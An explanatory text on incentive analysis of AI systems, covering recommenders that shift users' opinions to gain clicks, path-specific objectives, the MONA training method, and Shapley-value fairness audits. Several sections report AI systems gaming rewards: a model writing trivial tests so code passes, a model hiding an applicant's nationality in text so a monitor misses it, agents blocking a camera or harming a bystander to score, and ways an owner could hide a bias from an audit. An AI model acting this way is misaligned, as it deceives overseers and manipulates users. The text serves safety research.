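All five measures are correctly 0 for the common cause. For "or" they are all positive because they average over cases, including those in which Z is off and X decides the output. None of them describes the case with both inputs on, in which X makes no difference.

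## A content recommender and its users' opinions

A content recommender is a program that chooses which posts to show each user. If its designers reward it for clicks, it can sometimes get more clicks by changing users' opinions, because people with certain opinions click more often or more predictably. An overseer may want to know the recommender's total effect on opinions, which is how far it moves them. But much of the worry about recommenders is about why opinions move, and specifically whether changing them helps the program earn its reward. Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind have developed a test for this, and a recommender can pass it while changing opinions a great deal.

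### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse such systems with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions, which an agent makes, and others as utilities, whose expected total the agent maximises. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. All other arrows mean direct causation, as usual. To turn the diagram into a full model, the analyst gives every variable except the decisions a function and a noise term. A policy, a rule for choosing a decision based on the observations, supplies the missing function. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

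In the recommender's diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. The arrows are:

- original opinions → posts to show, because the recommender has a model of what the user thinks;
- original opinions → influenced opinions;
- posts to show → influenced opinions;
- posts to show → clicks;
- influenced opinions → clicks.

Suppose the recommender picks five posts in advance and suggests them one at a time, and a user who ignores a suggestion leaves the site. Users click a link to a cat post half the time. They click a link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads one becomes so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after it. The expected numbers of clicks are:

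Five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
Five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2

No mixture of the two kinds of post gets more clicks than five panda posts, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows panda posts and changes the opinions of 40% of its users.

### Value of control and the instrumental control incentive

A variable has value of control for an agent if the agent could increase its expected utility by setting that variable as well as making its own decision. Users' original opinions have value of control for the recommender, because if every user arrived already fond of pandas, five panda posts would get five clicks. But posts cannot change the opinions that users held before seeing them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same point about a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation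 even if it had no way to cause it. They conclude that value of control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

Their narrower concept, now called the instrumental control incentive, covers only what the agent can use its decision to influence. It relies on a nested counterfactual, which is a counterfactual inside another. Keep the agent's best decision, but let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the expected utility changes, the agent was gaining or losing something through X:

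E[R_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[R | o]

Here R is the total utility, o is what the agent observed, and X_d is the value X would have had under d. The agent has an incentive if, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some d.

If the recommender shows the five panda posts but opinions develop as they would have under five cat posts, nobody becomes fond of pandas. Users then click each link 40% of the time, and expected clicks fall from 2 to 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on opinions. The difference of 1.34 clicks is a path-specific effect, the part of the posts' effect on clicks that occurs through changes in opinions.

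The graphical test is much simpler. A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Carey (2024) proves both directions in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect utility through X, whatever functions are chosen. If there is a path, an incentive exists for some choices of functions, such as when each variable on the path copies the one before it, but not necessarily for all.

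Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X affects utility, there is an incentive on X. They also note that the graph shows only whether there is an incentive. The analyst needs the functions to calculate the 1.34 clicks.

An incentive is close to an intention, but definitions of intention can disagree even in this simple example. Under an established definition, which Carey calls additive intent, a system intends to influence X if a worse policy would do as well as the best one when given the best policy's effect on X. Cat posts would still get only 0.97 clicks from people who had become fond of pandas, so under this definition the recommender does not intend to change opinions when it chooses pandas over cats. Under Carey's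 own variant, subtractive intent, a system intends to influence X if the best policy would do no better than the worse one without its effect on X. Panda posts would get 0.66 clicks without the change of opinion, fewer than the 0.97 for cat posts, so under this definition the recommender does intend the change.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the new diagram, an arrow runs from original opinions to predicted clicks, and no arrows leave influenced opinions. The recommender can have no control incentive on influenced opinions because no path runs from its decision through them to its utility. This holds whatever functions relate the variables.

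In the example, the model predicts 0.97 clicks for cat posts and 0.66 for panda posts, so the recommender shows cats and nobody's opinion of pandas changes. The site loses about one click per user. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it shows people what they already like.

The predictions are hard to obtain. In Carey's version, the reward is the number of clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts, which change no opinions. No experiment can measure this directly, because no user can both see the real posts and keep the opinions they would have had without them. Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction, under certain assumptions. A cruder method learns only from users who have seen a single post, which discards most of a site's data.

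### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the remedy. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are delicate because it may be unethical to rank them. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid anyone to influence it on purpose. The system that computes an agent's reward is delicate because an agent that altered it might escape any penalty for doing so.

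A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state. To score an action a, the designers compute the reward that would follow if the agent took a but the delicate state Z developed as it would under some default action ā:

score of a = R_{a, Z_ā}

Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how Z changes on its own, or by freezing Z at its current value, as in the recommender example. The estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, or the incentive returns. When effects last for more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the score, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

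Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no points but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state. An agent with a path-specific objective computes every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it values the short way at nothing and takes the long way.

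| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected reward if barging cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent with random actions sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short route, because the objective stops it from using the person's position as a means but lets it respond to a change that has already happened. Designers could simply penalise barging in a setting this simple, but the method is for cases where nobody can specify the penalty, as with influence on opinions.

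Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on an existing simulation of a recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks learns to predict what users will click. Users who click become more active, and all users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Without intervention, this process favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated tastes as delicate and activity as something the networks could be allowed to influence. When scoring networks for replacement, they calculated each score as if tastes had developed without the recommender.

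Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of estimating the natural course of tastes slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the simulated trusted policy slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. In this simulation, people come to like what they see, and they do so faster when they see the same topic repeatedly, as they do with an accurate recommender. An earlier remedy, which moves recommenders to new groups of users at every step, at first reduced drift in the simulation by slowing learning, but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

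### An objection from mutual information

An agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without having any incentive to, if that variable shares mutual information with something that still earns a reward. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it as a limitation.

One example is a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. The game's matching algorithm chooses each new player's first opponent, who always wins. The player blames the defeat on the opponent's weapon and buys one like it. To stop the algorithm from exploiting this, the company rewards it for the purchases that a model predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

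Suppose the algorithm must choose between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking. Given the original ranking, the model predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so the remedy removes the algorithm's incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

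Now suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one, so the match changes the player's knowledge as well as the ranking. The new objective requires a prediction for a player who has learned about maces but still ranks the two weapons equally, and the company has no records of such a player. A model in which purchases depend on rankings and one in which they depend on knowledge both fit the records perfectly. If a longsword costs $3 and a mace $10, the first model predicts that this hypothetical player will spend $3, and the second predicts $10. With the second model, the algorithm promotes maces as much as it would without the new objective.

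This is the common-cause system from the previous section. The match is the common cause, and rankings and knowledge are both copies of it, so one cannot tell from the data which of them drives purchases.

A few exceptional players in the records might determine the prediction, but they would be a poor basis for it. For example, an artist who never noticed how well either weapon worked might still buy the mace for its looks, and the algorithm would then treat every player based on that one case. The company could instead also hold knowledge at its original value, then do the same for each other variable that moves with rankings. Each addition leaves the algorithm less to optimise, and eventually it might as well choose opponents at random.

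Everitt replied that a control incentive captures an agent's instrumental goals and was never meant to show that a variable is safe from side effects. The 2020 paper used the term "control incentive", and the word "instrumental" was later added to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable.

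Which of them is right depends on what drives purchases. If players buy what they know how to use, the change in rankings is a side effect, and the definition correctly excludes it. If they buy what they rank highly, but the learned model attributes the purchases to their knowledge, the algorithm earns rewards from distorted rankings even though its own model contains no path through them. The graphical test assumes that the agent's predictions follow the arrows in the diagram, and training data may not ensure that. A recommender has the same weakness whenever users' opinions change together with something it is still rewarded for, such as their familiarity with a topic.

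The verdict on the same program can also depend on which variable the analyst labels as the utility. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that learns to predict the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the actual reward is the utility, the program has a control incentive on the future state of its environment, because its actions affect that state and the state affects the reward. If the prediction is the utility, the program has no such incentive, because the prediction depends only on the present state and the action. Likewise, a recommender that maximises predicted clicks passes the test if the analyst treats the prediction as the utility. It would still show panda posts if its predictor had learned from people who grew fond of pandas along the way, because it would predict two clicks for those posts.

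### Side effects and stability

Side effects can be large even when the predictions are perfect. If users in the example clicked the first panda link 60% of the time instead of 40%, the predicted clicks based on their original opinions would be 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵ ≈ 1.38 for five panda posts, compared with 0.97 for cats. The recommender with the safer objective would therefore show pandas, and 60% of users would become fond of them. The diagram would be unchanged, and there would still be no control incentive on opinions.

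Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive on X, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves X away from its baseline value by more than a chosen threshold, whether or not this helps the agent. The graphical test is therefore easier to meet, since it requires only that X and some utility both lie downstream of the decision. Influenced opinions meet it under either reward, because posts affect opinions in both diagrams.

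One response is an impact measure, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when opinions move away from what they would have been under the baseline. The penalty puts opinions back on a path to the utility, so the recommender has a control incentive to keep them where they were. It might then hide a new hobby from someone who would have enjoyed it. Carey considers this an acceptable drawback if, for instance, politically motivated creators are pushing users towards extremism and the site wants its recommender to resist them. If the concern is manipulation by the recommender itself, Carey prefers a path-specific objective, which lets people's interests develop.

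Path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions that are not aimed at it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since they already withstand many influences. But if the posts that most interest a person also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to. A single example can show that a system is unstable, as the random recommender did in the simulation, but nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable.

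### The same analysis for language models

The most direct application to language models so far is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it trains an agent to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected future rewards. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) replaces the future rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be:

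Ordinary: immediate reward + expected future rewards
MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The paper analyses both methods with causal influence diagrams. Under ordinary training, an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no path leads from the action through later states to what the agent maximises. MONA blocks every path through later states, rather than only those through a chosen delicate variable as a path-specific objective does, so designers need not identify delicate variables in advance.

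Two of the experiments used models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Over ten runs, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, which affected how loans performed, and then decide whether to lend. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the text in a way that a monitor missed, but training with MONA did not teach it to do this.

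The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. When it did, multi-step hacking could return, because outcomes could again affect the reward. *MONA* also does not prevent hacks within a single step. A chatbot that tells users what they already believe earns its reward immediately, and an agent can still gain by making a human rater think well of an action. This is a serious gap for influence on opinions, because one persuasive reply may be enough to change one. The paper does not recommend the method for current systems, because it also prevents agents from learning good strategies that their overseers cannot foresee.

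*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast in a third setting, a grid world where an agent can block a camera in order to score twice. It then replaced the exact approval signal with learned ones. The hacking did not reappear in that pilot, but the agents underperformed because training had not optimised them enough, so it is still unknown whether the hacking would reappear under stronger optimisation.

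Other recent work tests whether incentives change behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places language-model agents in simulated workplaces where the files and blocked procedures, rather than the instructions, create a temptation. In one comparison, the agent is allowed to take a certain action in both conditions, but the action is useful for the task in only one. Any difference in how often agents take the action must therefore come from its usefulness. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the diagram analysis descriptive and proposes to measure how strongly behaviour responds when designers add an incentive. The response is zero if what designers describe as an incentive never enters the agent's decision problem.

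### Measuring the total effect

An overseer can use the incentive test to check whether a recommender's training could favour posts because they change opinions. The overseer can run it without data, before anyone uses the system, and a negative result holds for any functions that fit the diagram. But the overseer has to trust the diagram, and a negative result does not limit how far opinions will move.

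To measure the recommender's total effect on opinions, the site has to assign users at random to the recommender or a baseline feed and compare their opinions later. Logs are a poor substitute because users' original opinions confound the comparison. The site should also compare the whole distribution of opinions, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

For the panda example, with cat posts as the baseline feed, the two approaches give these results:

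| First panda links clicked | Reward | Posts shown | Control incentive on opinions | Users whose opinions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Actual clicks | Pandas | Yes | 40% |
| 40% | Predicted clicks | Cats | No | 0% |
| 60% | Actual clicks | Pandas | Yes | 60% |
| 60% | Predicted clicks | Pandas | No | 60% |

When users click 60% of first panda links, the experiment cannot distinguish the two recommenders, although only the one rewarded for actual clicks gains from the change in users' opinions. The incentive test does distinguish them, but its result for the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is the same whether that recommender changes most users' opinions or none.

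## An admissions model and a protected attribute

A university can leave race out of its admissions model's data and still get a model that treats racial groups differently, because the model may use something that race affects, such as an applicant's high school. Whether race then counts as influencing the decisions depends on the measure. This matters in practice because analysts often explain a model's decisions with Shapley values, and the two main versions can give different answers.

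### Value of information and response incentives

Everitt and colleagues describe such a case with a causal influence diagram. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the student's grade at university. Gender affects none of these. The model observes gender and high school, predicts the grade, and receives a reward for accuracy. The concern here is which parts of the world influence the program, rather than what the program could gain by influencing the world, as with the recommender.

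A variable has value of information if the model could get more reward by observing it. To test for this, an analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and checks whether the highest achievable reward rises. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening on it would sometimes change the decision. The model doesn't have to observe the variable directly, as long as it observes something the variable affects.

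Suppose two racial groups are of equal size, and 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 attend a good high school. At university, 90% of students from good schools get good grades, compared with 10% of other students. The most accurate model predicts good grades for everyone from a good school and for nobody else, and it is right 90% of the time. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, because race affects grades only through the school. But some students would have attended a different school and received a different prediction if they had belonged to the other group.

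If the university removes high school from the inputs, both results reverse. The model has no useful inputs left, so it predicts a good grade for everyone and is right 58% of the time. Race no longer affects anything the model observes, but observing race would now improve its predictions. It could predict good grades for group 1 and poor grades for group 0, and be right 66% of the time.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Accuracy with race added | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
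|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 90% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Gender only | 58% | 66% | Yes | No |

For the second row, Everitt and colleagues warn that a model can gain access to race through an unexpected correlation with another input. If the university later added home addresses, a model without high school data would have an incentive to use them as a proxy for race.

Both concepts have graphical tests. An observation has no value of information if the diagram implies that it is independent of the reward given the decision and the other observations. To test for response incentives, the analyst deletes the arrows from all such observations to the decision. A response incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a directed path still leads from it to the decision. Here the arrow from gender is deleted, but the path from race through high school remains. This result depends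 on the diagram being right. If lecturers marked students differently by race, race would affect grades directly and would have value of information even with high school among the inputs.

A response incentive is not always bad. For example, designers may want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button.

### Counterfactual fairness

A decision rule is counterfactually fair, under a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues published in 2017, if changing a person's sensitive attribute would not have changed the decision:

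P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

Here a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is any other value, o is what the model observed, and D_a′ is the decision the same person would have received with a′. The equation must hold for every decision d and every possible person. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate it if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A model could also be unfair with respect to gender, which is one of its inputs, but this would not improve its performance.

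The model that copies high school is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. The simplest assumption about how race affects school places is that everyone who would attend a good school as a member of group 0 would also attend one as a member of group 1. Under that assumption, half of the group 1 students at good schools would not have attended one had they belonged to group 0. Under other causal models that fit the same percentages, the share can be as high as three quarters.

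Some standards of fairness allow a university to treat high school as a legitimate consideration. Conditional statistical parity requires only that the decision not depend on the sensitive attribute among people with the same legitimate attributes. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, tests for this by shuffling the sensitive attribute among cases and measuring how much worse a predictor of the decisions becomes. With squared error, the predictor gets no worse exactly when the average decision does not depend on the sensitive attribute once the other attributes are known. Shuffling race has no effect on a model that copies high school, so this model meets conditional statistical parity but not counterfactual fairness. The two standards differ on whether high school is an acceptable reason for a decision, and a measure of influence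 cannot settle that question.

### The measures applied to one model

Suppose the university admits every applicant the model predicts will get a good grade, so that admission depends only on high school. The two groups' admission rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the average effect of group on admission is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Overall, 60% of applicants get in, so the entropy of the decision is 0.97 bits. Within the two groups it is 0.72 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.85, so group and decision share about 0.12 bits. Once the school is known, group adds no information about the decision. The decision is d = h, where h is high school, so its gradient with respect to group is 0.

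The Shapley value depends on the value function v(S), which here is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. There are two main candidates:

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version averages over people who share the known features. The interventional version, which gave the Shapley values for the two-input systems, fills in the rest with values from randomly chosen people, regardless of whether those values usually occur with the known ones. For an applicant from group 1 who went to a good school, they give:

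| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group known | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| School known | 1 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of group | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of school | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the conditional version, learning the group first raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8, and learning it second adds nothing, so the group's mean contribution is 0.1. In the interventional version, the group never adds anything.

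### Conditional against interventional Shapley values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values, in 2017. They defined it with conditional expectations, but because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional version is the correct definition. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the values entered into the program. Entering a different race does not change the school entered next to it, however race and school are related in the world. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution.

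In their example, a program outputs its first input and ignores its second, which is always a copy of the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input a Shapley value of 1/4. The rule that a null player gets zero still holds, because it applies to v, and under the conditional version v changes when the second input becomes known, even though the program never uses that input.

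Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that the conditional version may suggest that a model uses a feature an auditor has forbidden, even when the model ignores it. Their linear model, fitted to data on diabetes patients, used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave all ten a share of the credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten shares equal. When no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, knowing one feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit.

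Fairness is another argument for the conditional version. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on sex. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, because other features contain much the same information as sex. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional Shapley values were similar for both models. An owner who wanted to hide a bias could therefore pass an interventional audit without changing many decisions.

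The interventional version also tests models on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a husband who has never married, and models can behave unpredictably on these because the training data contained none. Frye and colleagues built artificial data in which outliers differed from other cases in five known features out of twenty. The interventional version failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. The conditional version made far fewer errors. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how earlier researchers exploited the problem. They took models that relied solely on sensitive features such as race and changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which made the Shapley values for those features vanish. The paper proposes restricting the interventional calculation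 to realistic inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application. The debate continues, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of analysis. For the admissions model, the interventional value of 0 correctly shows that the program does not use race, and the conditional value of 0.1 correctly shows that an applicant's race helps predict the decision. But the conditional value would be the same if race and school merely had a common cause, so it does not show that race affects anything.

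### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also use interventions, but on the person's features in the world rather than on the program's inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Setting race to group 1 then changes the chance of attending a good school, so v is 0.8 when only the group is set, and race gets a share of 0.1. The method also splits each share into a direct effect, which comes from putting the feature's value into the model, and an indirect effect, which comes from changes in other features. All of race's 0.1 is indirect. If race and school were related only through a common cause, setting race would not change the school, and race would get 0.

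Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., on two days with a temperature of about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The interventional Shapley values of Janzing and colleagues attribute both predictions mostly to the temperature. Causal Shapley values give part of the credit to the season because it affects the temperature, and 13 °C is cool for October but mild for December.

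Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional version but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Race then always comes before school, so its value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In a census model, they placed age, sex, native country and race before all other variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They also use a variant of the reverse order to test for discrimination that legitimate factors do not explain. In the admissions model, race has a value of 0 if school is treated as a legitimate factor and placed first.

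The table shows the share each method assigns to race for the same applicant, first assuming that race affects school and then assuming that the two have only a common cause.

| Method | Race affects school | Common cause only |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Causal | 0.1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Asymmetric Shapley values are sensitive to assumptions about order. Heskes and colleagues show this with exclusive or, where the shares for an output of 1 change abruptly from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2 if the analyst assumes that the first input precedes the second, even if the first has no effect on the second. Causal Shapley values do not change abruptly, but they also require assumptions about causes.

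None of these shares equals the average effect of 0.4, which is the most direct measure of whether race affects admission. The Shapley value compares an applicant with the average applicant rather than with someone from the other group, and the symmetric versions then split that difference between features.

### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice of value function as a catch-22. The interventional version depends on unrealistic inputs. The conditional version requires a distribution for every subset of features, and its results depend on which features the analyst lists. If the admissions data contained a second column that duplicated high school, the decisions would stay the same, but race would come first in a third of the orders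 instead of half. Its share would fall from 0.1 to 0.067, so two auditors of the same model could report different figures for race.

These objections have partial replies. Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the conditional version for large data sets, one of which trains a second model to predict v directly. Asymmetric values solve the problem of duplicates if the analyst places the duplicate after the original, because the duplicate then gets no share and the other shares stay the same. Kumar and colleagues respond that the explanation then depends heavily on what the analyst already believes about the causes.

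They also object to the additivity axiom, which suits models that add up separate contributions but not models in which features interact. Suppose a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. Knowing only some of them leaves the average output at zero, so all inputs get equal shares, however large or small their values are. These equal shares do not show which input to change, though a defender could say they are fair because no input changes the average output unless the rest are also known.

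*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents a related problem for models with yes-or-no inputs. It counts a feature as irrelevant to a decision if the feature belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the decision, and shows that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones by Shapley value. Even in a simple model, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. For example, let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let the model output 1 unless X is 0 and Z is 1. When both are 1, the value of X guarantees the output, so Z is irrelevant. But Z has a Shapley value of −1/8, because knowing only that Z is 1 lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2.

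Applicants often want to know how to get a better decision, and Shapley values can mislead them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and x gets a Shapley value of 2. They might take this large positive value as a reason to raise x further, which would lower their score.

Advice also requires knowing how the world works, not just the model. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Everyone with more than a million in savings rents a safety deposit box, so a model could correctly predict that people with boxes get loans, but renting a box would not help anyone else get one. An explanation can also fail by omitting something. An applicant who earns 50,000 and made an initial deposit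 of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which is enough for the loan. If the bank said only that this income and deposit were sufficient, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and lose the loan. Beckers therefore proposes that explanations also state which variables must be left alone.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the Shapley value's many subsets by moving all inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adding up the gradients along the way:

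IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integrated gradients method requires a model with gradients, so it cannot be used on models built from decision trees. Its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Janzing and colleagues restate a theorem that it is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that treats symmetric inputs alike. The Shapley value can differ because it averages over many paths, each of which switches inputs on one at a time. For f = x²z with a baseline of zero, both inputs at 1 and absent features set to the baseline, the Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both are switched on. Integrated gradients give 2/3 to x and 1/3 to z.

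Choosing a baseline poses the same problem as choosing a value function, because someone has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. If the baseline for the admissions model is an applicant from a poor school, the school gets 1 for our applicant and race gets 0. If the baseline is an applicant from a good school, both get 0, although the decision copies high school. For the same reason, if the baseline is an all-black image, a black pixel always gets 0, even if making it white would change the model's answer. Averaging over baselines drawn from the data gives the school 0.4, but it brings back unrealistic combinations of inputs.

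### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear cannot reliably show how a model would respond to a change in a feature. These methods include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

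The theorems rest on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the current input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

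Suppose an admissions model uses only an entrance test score. Its output is 0.2 at the baseline score of 0 and 0.7 at an applicant's score of 60. Completeness fixes the score's attribution at 0.5, the difference between the two outputs. But the output could be rising, falling or flat around 60, so the attribution does not show whether a slightly higher score would help. Conversely, two models that behave identically around 60 can have different outputs at 0 and so give the score different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the current input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its attribution.

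It follows that no test based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose a user wants to determine whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. The test's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models of the second. For every complete and linear method:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

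A coin toss that ignores the model achieves exactly 1. The same limit applies to determining whether a feature matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. The theorems show that near-zero Shapley values do not justify that conclusion.

These results cover the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for the models people actually train. To check, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to move a feature and which features mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

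Three approaches escape the theorems. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. If the question is about a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers it. And a user who can run the model can change the feature many times and look at the output. For a single feature, suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output as the feature moves by up to δ. Then n random trials raise no false alarms and detect the change with a probability of at least

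1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The number of trials needed to detect a dependence grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one example with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 trials are enough to detect the dependence more than 90% of the time.

The theorems don't cover a two-valued feature such as group in the example, but an auditor can check whether the model uses group without an attribution method, by changing the group entered for an applicant and running the model again. This test would give the same answer as the interventional Shapley value, and it would also miss the effect of race through high school.

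### Attributions in audits

Two recent mathematical results give auditors further reason for caution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions, so agreement between two methods that satisfy them is weak evidence that either is right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. If high school and home address carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the school and another a model that relies on the address. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then change between runs, while a stable ranking would have to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The paper derives a similar impossibility for fairness audits.

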